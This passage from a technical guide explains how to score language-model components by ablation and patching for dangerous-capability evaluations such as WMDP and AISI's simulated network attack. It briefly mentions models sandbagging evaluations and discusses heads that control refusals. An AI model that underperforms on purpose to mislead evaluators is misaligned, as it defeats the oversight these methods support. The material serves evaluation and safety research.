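Some evidence supports the first substitution. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about as well on those questions as on the public biology questions, before and after the researchers trained hazardous knowledge out of the models. The second substitution is weaker because a high score does not demonstrate an operational capability. Li and colleagues do argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A component that ranks high on WMDP may help the model retrieve hazardous facts, but the ranking does not show which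 components help it plan.

The three subjects also need separate rankings. *ICCU* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from models, uses 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Cybersecurity makes up 54% of the total, so a pooled score would mostly reflect that subject.

Next, the evaluator has to decide which questions to keep. Zephyr 7B, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, answered 42.9% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. Suppose that it knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest:

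$$k + 0.25\,(1-k) = 0.429 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 0.24$$

On that assumption, the model knew about 24% of the answers and guessed another 19% correctly. On roughly three quarters of the questions, it had no knowledge for an ablation to remove, so changes in accuracy on those questions are noise.

One remedy for lucky guesses is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders, and keep it only if the model is right every time. With four options per question, four independent guesses would all be right only once in 256 tries. Shuffling does not filter out questions that the model consistently gets right for a bad reason, such as picking the longest option. The intact model's accuracy on the remaining questions is 100%, so ablation cannot raise it, and accuracy can no longer be used to find components that hurt performance. To find those, an evaluator should keep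 some questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

The wording of the prompts also matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which studies circuits rather than single-component scores, finds that the circuit can change when researchers draw new prompts from the same source and often changes when they rephrase the template. If a target set asks a question in only one way, the scores may rank components by how well they handle that phrasing.

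### Writing matched prompts

The difference between a prompt and its partner determines what a counterfactual score measures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If the partner is the same sentence in Italian, the test finds components that carry information about the language. If the partner names the Louvre, the test finds components that handle the landmark and recall its location. Changing "the city of" to "the country of" in a prompt would pick out the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

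The test cannot detect anything that the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploration, when a researcher wants to learn what each component tracks, and a wider range of differences for confirming a complete circuit. Ranking components is exploration, so the recommendation for small differences applies.

A pair of prompts for a knowledge test might use harmless chemistry questions. The first prompt asks which element has atomic number 26, with the options cobalt, iron, nickel and copper, so the answer is B. The second asks about atomic number 27, with the same options in the same order, so the answer is A. Because the prompts share a subject and format, a component that only detects a four-option question will score close to zero. However, a head that only carries the number 26 to the end of the prompt will score high, even if it has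 nothing to do with chemistry. The pair therefore narrows the search to components that handle the question's content, whether or not they store facts.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, change the instruction while keeping the facts and the permitted answers the same. Each prompt gives the model three facts about which of the points A, B and C have arrows between them. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and the other asks whether an arrow runs directly from A to C. The main comparison uses cases where the two instructions require opposite answers. Their importance scores use mean ablation, but the same pairs would suit counterfactual ablation if an evaluator wanted to know how a model works out which task to do. For a cybersecurity test, both prompts might show the same program, with one asking for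 its security flaw and the other for its output.

WMDP questions do not come in pairs like these, and someone with the right expertise would have to write a partner for each one.

### Separating ability from willingness

On harmful requests, a model may know the answer and decline to give it. If it attempts a share $a$ of the requests and succeeds on a share $c$ of those attempts, its overall success rate is $ac$. With primes for the values after ablation, the importance score is

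$$s = ac - a'c'$$

A change in willingness ($a$) and a change in ability ($c$) can therefore produce the same score or cancel each other out. Suppose the intact model attempts half of the requests and succeeds on 80% of its attempts.

| | Attempts | Success when attempting | Overall success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 50% | 80% | 40% | |
| Head 1 ablated | 90% | 80% | 72% | −0.32 |
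| Head 2 ablated | 25% | 80% | 20% | +0.20 |
| Head 3 ablated | 67% | 60% | 40% | 0 |

Only head 3 contributes to the ability, and its score is zero. Head 1 looks harmful because ablating it makes the model refuse less, and head 2 looks important because ablating it makes the model refuse more. Research on safety-related attention heads suggests that refusals can depend heavily on a few heads, so heads like 1 and 2 could well appear near the top or bottom of a real ranking.

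WMDP's usual scoring method avoids much of this problem. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit (the raw score a model gives each possible next token), so the method produces an answer even when the most likely next token would begin a refusal. But a tendency to refuse could still weaken the model's preference for the right letter, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may keep hazardous knowledge while refusing to answer. To check whether knowledge remained after they had trained it out of their models, they trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the internal activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

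For tasks with written answers, evaluators should count refusals separately and compare success only on prompts the model attempted both before and after the ablation. Otherwise, an ablation that led the model to attempt harder requests would seem to reduce its ability. A developer could also rank components in a version of the model without refusal training, if one exists, but would need to check that the ranking also holds for the version it plans to release.

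### Four ways to measure the answer

Let $z_v$ be the model's logit for token $v$, and let $r$ be the right answer and $w$ a chosen wrong one.

- Logit difference is $z_r - z_w$. It is positive when the model prefers the right answer to the chosen wrong one.
- Probability is the share that the model assigns to the right answer, $p(r) = e^{z_r} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$.
- Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the highest logit among the permitted answers and 0 otherwise.
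- KL divergence measures how far the ablated model's probabilities $q$ have moved from the intact model's probabilities $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Since the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the ablated model's divergence is the importance score, without subtracting a baseline.

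With four options, the evaluator has to choose what to subtract from the right answer's logit to get the logit difference. If it is the highest wrong answer's logit, the difference is positive exactly when the model is right. Subtracting the average of the wrong answers' logits gives a steadier measure, but the difference can be positive when the model is wrong. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 5 and the others have 6, 0 and 0, the model picks a wrong answer, but the difference is +3. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the right answer's logit relative to the change in the average over all four options. Some components help by lowering the wrong options' logits, which the right answer's logit alone would not show.

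The choice of metric can reverse a ranking even with only two prompts and two options. For example, say the intact model has a logit difference of 6 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. Ablating component P affects only the first prompt, and ablating component Q affects only the second.

| | Logit differences | Fall in mean logit difference | Fall in mean probability | Fall in accuracy | Mean KL divergence |
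|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 and 1 | | | | |
| P ablated | 3 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Q ablated | 6 and −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.177 | 0.5 | 0.129 |

P is twice as important as Q by logit difference, but Q comes first on the other three metrics, and by a factor of about eight on probability. With two options, a logit difference of $d$ gives the right answer a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

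This curve is nearly flat when the model is confident. Ablating P lowers the logit difference on the first prompt from 6 to 3, but the probability only falls from 99.8% to 95.3%. Ablating Q lowers the logit difference on the second prompt by half as much, from 1 to −0.5, and the probability falls from 73.1% to 37.8%. The curve's slope is $p(1-p)$, which is about 80 times larger at $d=1$ than at $d=6$.

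The web version of Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warns about this. Most patching effects add up roughly linearly in logits, but probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks the rest. Accuracy registers an effect only if it crosses the threshold. The guide recommends using several metrics, including at least one that is roughly linear in the logits, such as logit difference or log probability. But log probability is close to linear only when the right answer is unlikely. In the example, it also flattens out near certainty, falling by an average of 0.023 for P and 0.330 for Q.

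Whether P or Q is more important depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Ablating P removes more of the model's preference for the right answer, while ablating Q changes an answer. Q therefore matters more for predicting how far a benchmark result would fall. For finding components that carry knowledge, logit difference seems a better basis for ranking, because accuracy depends on how close each question already was to the threshold. If the second prompt had started at 2 instead of 1, ablating Q would have lowered its logit difference by the same 1.5 and changed no answers.

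The averaging method can also reverse the ranking of P and Q. Some researchers divide the fall in logit difference by the intact value to get a percentage. If the evaluator averages first and then divides, P removes 43% and Q removes 21%. If the evaluator divides on each prompt and then averages, P removes 25% and Q removes 75%, because the second prompt's small intact difference inflates the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that the order of averaging also matters for circuit faithfulness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces some extreme results to a similar cause, as its worst faithfulness scores came from prompts where the model's behaviour was weak to begin with. Averaging the raw falls in logit difference avoids the problem.

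### The 2023 comparison by Zhang and Nanda

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic study of how much these choices matter. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another, and Zhang and Nanda tested the form that restores activations. They saved a model's activations on a normal prompt, ran the model on an altered prompt, and then ran the altered prompt again with one component's activation restored to its saved value. For example, if the normal prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restoring a component brings back the answer "Paris", that component carries relevant information. Ablation works in the opposite direction, starting from a normal run and disrupting one component.

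They measured recovery by logit difference as

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{normal}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. They also measured recovery by probability and KL divergence.

Gaussian noise and token replacement are two methods of input corruption, which means altering the prompt and is separate from the choice of replacement values in ablation. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the key words' embeddings, the numerical representations the model starts with. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower", which gives a normal prompt with a different answer.

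The factual recall experiment used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with an influential earlier study that also used noise. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared. The peak remained two to five times higher with noise when the number of blocks restored together varied. But on addition and subtraction problems with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, token replacement produced a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

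The method also changed which attention heads they found. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they altered the second mention of the repeated name and averaged over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average effect. Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads involved, so Zhang and Nanda could count how many of them each method found. With probability as the metric, the results were:

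| Heads in the known circuit | Found with token replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the right name into the answer | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which signal that a name has appeared twice | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads, which largely determine the name movers' output | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
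| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Both methods missed most of the name movers, which affect the answer directly. When Zhang and Nanda altered the first two names instead, most combinations of method and metric found all three, so the choice of words to alter mattered at least as much as the method of altering them.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise removes information but also disrupts the model's normal workings. On normal prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, whereas token replacement kept the pattern but swapped the names' roles. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought recovery to 1.04 under token replacement but only 0.49 under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits the results on spoofing, since both involve activations that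 the model would not normally produce.

Probability could also miss harmful heads because it had little room to fall. With token replacement, the altered prompt already lowered the right name's average probability to 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03, and the cutoff for detection was a fall of 0.027. Restoring one of the two harmful heads, known as negative name movers, lowered it by only 0.022, so probability missed that head, although logit difference detected it. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and probability missed both harmful heads.

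In ablation, the same problem arises at the other end of the scale. If the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, ablating a harmful component can raise that probability by at most 0.02, whereas logit difference has no upper limit. If an evaluator filters the target set for questions the model answers confidently, harmful components are therefore hard to detect with probability as well as with accuracy.

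Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement and logit difference, and considered KL divergence a reasonable alternative. They valued logit difference partly because it cancels effects that the answers share. For example, if a head raises the logits of all names equally, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names does not change.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Researchers have largely adopted the recommendation on metrics. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes normalised recovery of the logit difference as standard. Gaussian noise has become less common. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that few researchers had used it recently, partly because the model can still recover the right answer if the noise level is slightly lower.

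Later studies also support the broader warning about sensitivity. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, in one case with a Llama model, changing both the patching method and the way of combining scores across prompts gave an almost entirely different circuit, with an overlap of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two settings changed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) concerns an image model, but it finds that studies often leave the replacement value, metric and reference prompts unstated.

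A ranking can, however, stay nearly the same when the metric changes. In a study of how models follow instructions, *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a metric based on how closely the model's internal state matched a reference vector, and the two picked out nearly the same heads and neurons. Neither metric was accuracy or probability, so this agreement does not resolve the conflict in the two-prompt example. An evaluator can test whether a ranking depends on the metric with little extra compute by calculating several metrics from the same runs.

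The largest revision concerns the direction of patching. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration and left the comparison with disruption to others. Barez and colleagues treat ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary and restoration as a test of whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small circuit in which components A and B both feed into C to explain why the results can differ.

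If component C needs both A and B, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so ablation identifies both. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so restoration misses components that only work together. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough to recover the behaviour, but ablating A alone has no effect because B still works. Ablation therefore misses components that have a working backup.

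*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found a large difference between restoration and disruption scores, though it used a gradient-based estimate rather than separate patching runs. Component scores had a long tail reaching about 1.2 under restoration but were concentrated within about 0.04 of zero under disruption. A score threshold chosen for one direction would not work for the other. The lists of heads in Zhang and Nanda's study are also poor predictions of an ablation ranking, even with the same prompts and metric.

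### Correct answers or the model's own answers

Unlike accuracy, KL divergence doesn't require an answer key. It measures how much a component affects the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is right or wrong. Zephyr 7B got 57.1% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions wrong, and under KL divergence a component that supports those wrong answers counts as important. KL divergence also cannot distinguish a component that helps from one that hurts, because any change in the model's behaviour increases it.

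Probability and logit difference work with either reference. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) pairs each arithmetic problem with a version that has the sign flipped, and records the model's answer to each. Its metric is the log probability of the model's answer to the original problem minus that of its answer to the flipped one, and it doesn't use the correct answers. This suits a study of how a model does arithmetic, including how it makes mistakes.

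A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, so correct answers are a better reference than the model's own answers wherever they exist. They matter most if the model might be sandbagging, since its own answers would then reflect the underperformance. If the evaluator has kept only questions that the model answers correctly, the two references give the same target, and KL divergence differs from a metric based on the correct answer mainly in also counting changes among the wrong options. KL divergence is worth computing over the four letters alone, because over the whole vocabulary it would also rise if an ablation led the model to begin with "The answer is" instead of a letter.

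Open-ended tasks often have no single correct answer, so the model's own output may be the only practical reference. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses the model's sampled response as the reference in open-ended generation.

### Long tasks and their proxies

A multiple-choice question takes one pass through the model, while a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may take millions of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed an average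 of 22 steps. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ablating every head on such a test would take a very large amount of compute. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten attempts per head would mean 10,240 attempts and up to about a trillion tokens, and a model able to finish the range would probably have more heads. The results would also be noisy. If the true success rate is 30%, all ten attempts will fail 2.8% of the time ($0.7^{10}$) even when the ablated head has no effect, so about 29 of the 1,024 heads would look essential by chance.

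Partial credit helps reduce the noise. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores each attempt by how far it got. This gets more information from each attempt but does not reduce the compute an attempt takes.

Shorter tasks with a checkable result are a compromise. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ablates growing groups of heads and lets the model write out full solutions to school-level math problems, scoring only whether the final number is right. The score reflects several steps of reasoning, and the test takes a small fraction of the resources needed to run a network attack. A cybersecurity evaluator could similarly use small exercises that each test one skill from the longer attack.

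A next-token score requires the least compute. The evaluator takes the transcript of a successful attempt, stops just before an important action, and measures how much each ablation lowers the log probability of the action the model took. This needs only one pass per component at each stopping point, but it leaves out much of what makes the full task hard. The ablated model never has to recover from its own mistakes, because the transcript up to that point is fixed. If the ablation shifts probability to a different command that would work equally well, the score counts that as a loss. And if the intact model wrote down a plan early on, the plan is already in the transcript at every later stopping point, so a head that was essential for making the plan could score zero at all those points.

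Using stopping points from both before and after the plan reduces the last problem. The evaluator can also check the proxy by running the full task with a few high-scoring heads ablated, then doing the same for a few heads chosen at random. With three heads in each group and ten attempts per head, this takes 60 attempts instead of 10,240. If ablating the high-scoring heads makes no more difference than ablating the random ones, the evaluator has little reason to trust the next-token ranking for the long task.

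## Scoring every component: single ablations, joint ablations and gradient estimates

Once the evaluator has chosen a corruption, a target set and a metric, the simplest way to score the components is to ablate them one at a time. The results are easy to interpret, but this takes a lot of compute in large models and gives low scores to components that have a working backup.

### One component at a time

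1. Run the intact model on every prompt in the target set and record the metric for each.
2. Compute the replacement values. For mean ablation, run the model on the reference set, cache (save) each component's activations and average them. For counterfactual ablation, run the matched prompts and cache the activations from each.
3. Run the first target prompt again with one component's activation replaced, and subtract the new metric value from the intact one.
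4. Repeat step 3 for the other prompts. The average difference is the component's importance score.
5. Restore the component and move on to the next.

With $K$ components, $N$ target prompts and $R$ reference prompts, this takes $N + R + KN$ runs. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, so $K$ is 1,056. For 200 target prompts and 1,000 reference prompts, the total is

$$200 + 1{,}000 + 1{,}056 \times 200 = 212{,}400$$

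If prompts average 300 tokens, the model processes about 64 million tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a single attempt at its simulated network attack, so scoring every head and block in a model of this size is feasible when the metric needs only one pass per prompt. Ablating a head in layer 20 doesn't change the outputs of the first 19 layers, so the evaluator can start each run from the cached residual stream at the ablated layer, which saves almost half of the computation on average.

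Resample ablation takes more runs because the score depends on which donor prompt the evaluator draws. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how language models respond to ablation, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found substantial variation between donors and used 15 of them. Using 15 donors here would raise the number of ablated runs from 211,200 to about 3.2 million.

### When direct scoring takes too much compute

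In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters. They wanted importance scores for its components on 14 language tasks, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. The model has 64 layers, each with one MLP block and 72 attention heads.

Bansal and colleagues set each MLP block's output to zero and measured the fall in accuracy. This took $64 \times 14 \times 3 = 2{,}688$ evaluations of the ablated model. Doing the same for the 4,608 heads would have taken 193,536 evaluations, each covering a whole test. They judged this infeasible and estimated the heads' scores from gradients instead.

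Smaller components make the problem worse. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each token position separately, since an ablation can target a single position. By that count, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron components on a 1,024-token prompt.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an ablation without running it. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component.

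Let $M(a)$ be the metric when a component's activation is $a$. Its normal activation is $h$ and the replacement is $\tilde h$. If the metric changed in a straight line between the two, its value after ablation would be

$$M(\tilde h) \approx M(h) + (\tilde h - h)^\top \nabla M(h)$$

Subtracting this from $M(h)$ gives the estimated importance score:

$$\hat s = (h - \tilde h)^\top \nabla M(h)$$

Each pair of prompts takes two forward passes, one for $h$ and one for $\tilde h$, and one backward pass, so 200 pairs take 400 forward and 200 backward passes. Since a backward pass takes at most about twice the compute of a forward pass, the total is equivalent to at most about 800 forward passes, compared with 211,200 for direct ablation.

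For zero ablation, the estimate is the activation times the gradient. Bansal and colleagues used this formula with prediction error as the metric, and took the absolute value for each example before averaging. Absolute values stop opposite effects on different prompts from cancelling, but they also hide whether a head helps or hurts. An evaluator who needs that information should also average the signed estimates.

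The metric also has to change smoothly, as logit difference and log probability do. Accuracy stays constant until an answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the estimate would make every component look unimportant.

Attribution patching can misestimate the effect of an ablation because the gradient only describes how the output changes near the current activation. In the earlier toy model, the output depends on component $D$ through $D^2$. When $D$ is 2, the gradient is 4. Replacing 2 with −2 changes $D$ by −4, so the estimated change in the output is $4 \times (-4) = -16$, giving an importance score of 16. The true change is zero because both squares are 4. Replacing $D$ with zero gives an estimated change of −8, twice the true change of −4.

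An evaluator can catch an overestimate like this by ablating the components with the largest estimates and measuring the real effects, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. With 200 prompts, verifying the top 100 components takes 20,000 runs. Underestimates are more serious, because a component with an estimate near zero won't be among those checked.

### Improving the estimates

Kramár and colleagues tested models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and traced underestimates to two causes.

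One cause is saturation. An attention head scores each position by comparing its key with the current position's query, then converts the scores into weights. When one position gets nearly all the weight, small changes to the query barely affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change can still shift the weight to another position. Suppose there are two positions and the first scores 8 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. If the replacement query makes the first score 2 lower than the second, its weight falls to 0.12. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003, about 260 times too small.

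The other cause is cancellation. If a component adds 10 to the metric directly but lowers it by 9 through later components, its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero.

AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, has a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fix doesn't apply when the evaluator replaces a head's whole output, although saturation in later heads can still distort that estimate.

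GradDrop addresses cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction. In the example above, if the negative path ran entirely through one layer of a 32-layer model, GradDrop would give about 0.32. This is still below the true value of 1, but the component would no longer disappear from the ranking.

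On a prompt asking which country a city is in, recalculating the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement among attention components in Pythia 12B, and GradDrop found the neurons with the largest effects that the original method had missed. GradDrop helped less over a set of prompts because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt. For sets of prompts, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend attribution patching with recalculated attention weights but without GradDrop for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They measured how quickly each method found the components with the largest effects, and their results support using the estimates to decide what to ablate first. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether the estimated scores were the right size.

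Integrated gradients deals with curvature by averaging the gradient along a path from the replacement to the normal activation:

$$\hat s_{\text{IG}} = (h - \tilde h)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla M\big(\tilde h + t\,(h - \tilde h)\big)\,dt$$

For $D$, the gradient runs evenly from −4 to 4, so its average is zero and the estimate is correct. When only one component moves along the path, the integral gives exactly the ablation score, but doing this separately for every component would take more compute than ablating them all. Moving many components together reduces the compute enough to make the method practical, but the result is no longer exact because the components can affect one another.

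Relevance patching changes how the backward pass treats the model's nonlinear parts. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its parts. When calculating the coefficient, it holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisor constant. Where the model multiplies two signals that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient to avoid counting the contribution twice.

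Treating $D^2$ as such a product gives a coefficient of 2 instead of 4. The estimated change under zero ablation is then −4, which is correct. But the estimate for replacing 2 with −2 is −8, when the true change is zero, so relevance patching does not solve the problem for every corruption.

Jafari and colleagues compared estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the estimates' correlation with activation patching results was 0.006 using attribution patching and 0.956 using relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Relevance patching also needs a separate set of rules for each architecture. In a separate test on grammatical agreement in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, circuits found with relevance patching were about as faithful as those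 found with integrated gradients.

| Method | What it uses to estimate the effect | Passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | the gradient at the normal activation | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| AtP\* | recalculated attention weights, and gradients with one layer blocked at a time | the above, plus less than 2 forward passes and up to 1 backward pass per layer |
| Integrated gradients | the average gradient along a path | a forward and a backward pass at each step, with 10 steps in Jafari and colleagues' test |
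| Relevance patching | a coefficient that treats some nonlinear parts as constant | 2 forward, 1 backward |

The direction of the estimate also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes its relevance-patching gradient from the run on the corrupted input, so it estimates the effect of restoring a component instead of ablating it.

Direct ablation avoids these approximations and takes a manageable amount of compute for heads and MLP blocks in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient estimates become worthwhile for single neurons, individual token positions and much larger models. Gradient-based methods can also disagree with one another, so it makes sense to verify the top components from more than one method.

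### Backups and self-repair

Direct ablation measures the effect of disabling one component exactly, but that effect may be a poor measure of how much the component does in the intact model. As the earlier circuit with components A and B showed, ablating one component misses any that has a working backup. Ablating both heads of such a pair at once reveals the dependence. If a correct answer counts as 1, the scores are:

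| | Score of A alone | Score of B alone | Score of A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A gradient estimate does not reveal the backup either, because it approximates the same single ablation.

A backup may be active all the time, or it may become more active only when something else fails. McGrath and colleagues found the second pattern, called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport an athlete played, and measured the logit of the model's preferred next token relative to the average logit.

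One study compared two measures of importance for every attention layer and MLP block. The first was the fall in the logit under resample ablation, and the second was the layer's direct contribution to the output, calculated by passing its output straight to the final step that produces the logits. The researchers expected ablation to have at least as large an effect, since it removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. But the two measures disagreed in most layers, and the direct contribution was usually larger.

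This happened because later parts of the model responded to the ablation. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 increased its contribution, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks normally lower the preferred token's logit, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that raised it was ablated.

In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributed 10 logits would get an ablation score of only about 3. Ablation scores still carried some information, but ranking layers by score could put such a layer far too low. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers, so the 70% figure does not measure how well one head can replace another.

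This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore cannot be the only cause of self-repair, though earlier researchers suspected it was responsible.

In later work on individual heads, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the effect needs no backup component. With a head ablated and every later component frozen except the final normalisation, the model still recovered a significant part of the lost logit difference. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output can shrink the stream, and dividing by the smaller size then amplifies what remains.

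For example, suppose the stream is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the logit is the first number divided by the length, or 0.8. Ablating a head that had added 2 to the first number leaves (2, 3). The new length is about 3.61, so the logit falls to 0.55. It would have fallen to 0.4 if the divisor had stayed at 5, so normalisation offsets 39% of the loss.

We found no studies of self-repair in models from 2025 or 2026. The 2026 ablations of induction heads mentioned earlier showed signs of compensation, but they were done on the much older GPT-2 family. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the 70% figure applies to a current model and would have to test for backup components directly.

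### Direct, indirect and total effects

The disagreement that McGrath and colleagues found comes from measuring two different effects. There are three in all, and an evaluator can measure each for a single head:

- Total effect: replace the head's output and let the rest of the model respond. This is the ordinary ablation score.
- Direct effect: run the model normally, then swap the head's original output for the replacement at the very end. Later components keep their normal outputs.
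- Indirect effect: replace the head's output during the run, then put the original output back at the very end. Only the changes in later components remain.

If a head directly adds 10 to the right answer's logit and later components make up 7 when it is ablated, the direct effect is 10, the indirect effect is −7 and the total effect is 3. (With normalisation, the effects do not add up quite so neatly.)

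*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of effect can change the description of a head. Successor heads help a model continue ordered sequences, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues ablated one in Pythia 1.4B on ordinary text, found the places where prediction error rose, and calculated how much of the total rise came from those where the head was continuing a sequence.

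| Effect | Share under mean ablation | Share under resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

The choice of corruption made little difference, but the type of effect made a large difference. Judged by indirect effects alone, continuing a sequence would rank behind two of the head's other behaviours, copying earlier tokens and predicting items further along in a sequence. Each percentage is a share of that effect's own total, so the direct and indirect percentages do not add up to the total-effect percentage or show which effect was larger overall.

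Direct effects take little compute to measure because one intact run provides every component's output. But a direct-effect ranking cannot replace an ablation ranking because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, it misses components that only pass information to others, including everything at positions before the last token. In the factual-recall study, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

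Comparing a head's direct and total effects is more useful than looking at either alone. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, the head may well have a backup, or a later component may be suppressing its output. Such a head should be included in joint ablations even though its ordinary score is low.

### Ablating pairs and groups

The most straightforward way to find backups is to ablate components together. For heads A and B, the interaction is

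$$I(A,B) = s(\{A,B\}) - s(A) - s(B)$$

It is 1 when either head is enough and −1 when both are needed, so a large positive value suggests that the heads can replace each other.

Llama 3.1 8B has 523,776 pairs of heads. Ablating every pair on 200 prompts would take about 105 million runs, and would still miss any function that each of three heads can perform alone. Choosing 30 candidate heads by comparing direct and total effects leaves 435 pairs, which take 87,000 runs.

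Ablating components in groups reduces the number of runs further. The evaluator can ablate one block of components at a time, then individually ablate the members of the blocks with the largest effects. With 1,024 heads in 32 blocks of 32, testing every block and then each head in the top three takes 128 runs per prompt instead of 1,024. However, if helpful and harmful components share a block, their effects may cancel.

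Grouping by layer also handles self-repair badly. Attention layers 18 and 20 would be in different blocks, so each could still compensate when the other is ablated. Blocks that mix heads from different layers are more likely to contain both a head and its backup.

Some studies ablate random groups of components within a layer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from corrupted inputs rather than from ablation, describes a test on random sets of four, six or all eight heads in each layer. The test makes the selected heads attend equally to every position up to the current one. They can no longer attend selectively, but they still carry information about the prompt, so an evaluator who adopted this design might want a more complete ablation.

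### Fitting scores to random subsets

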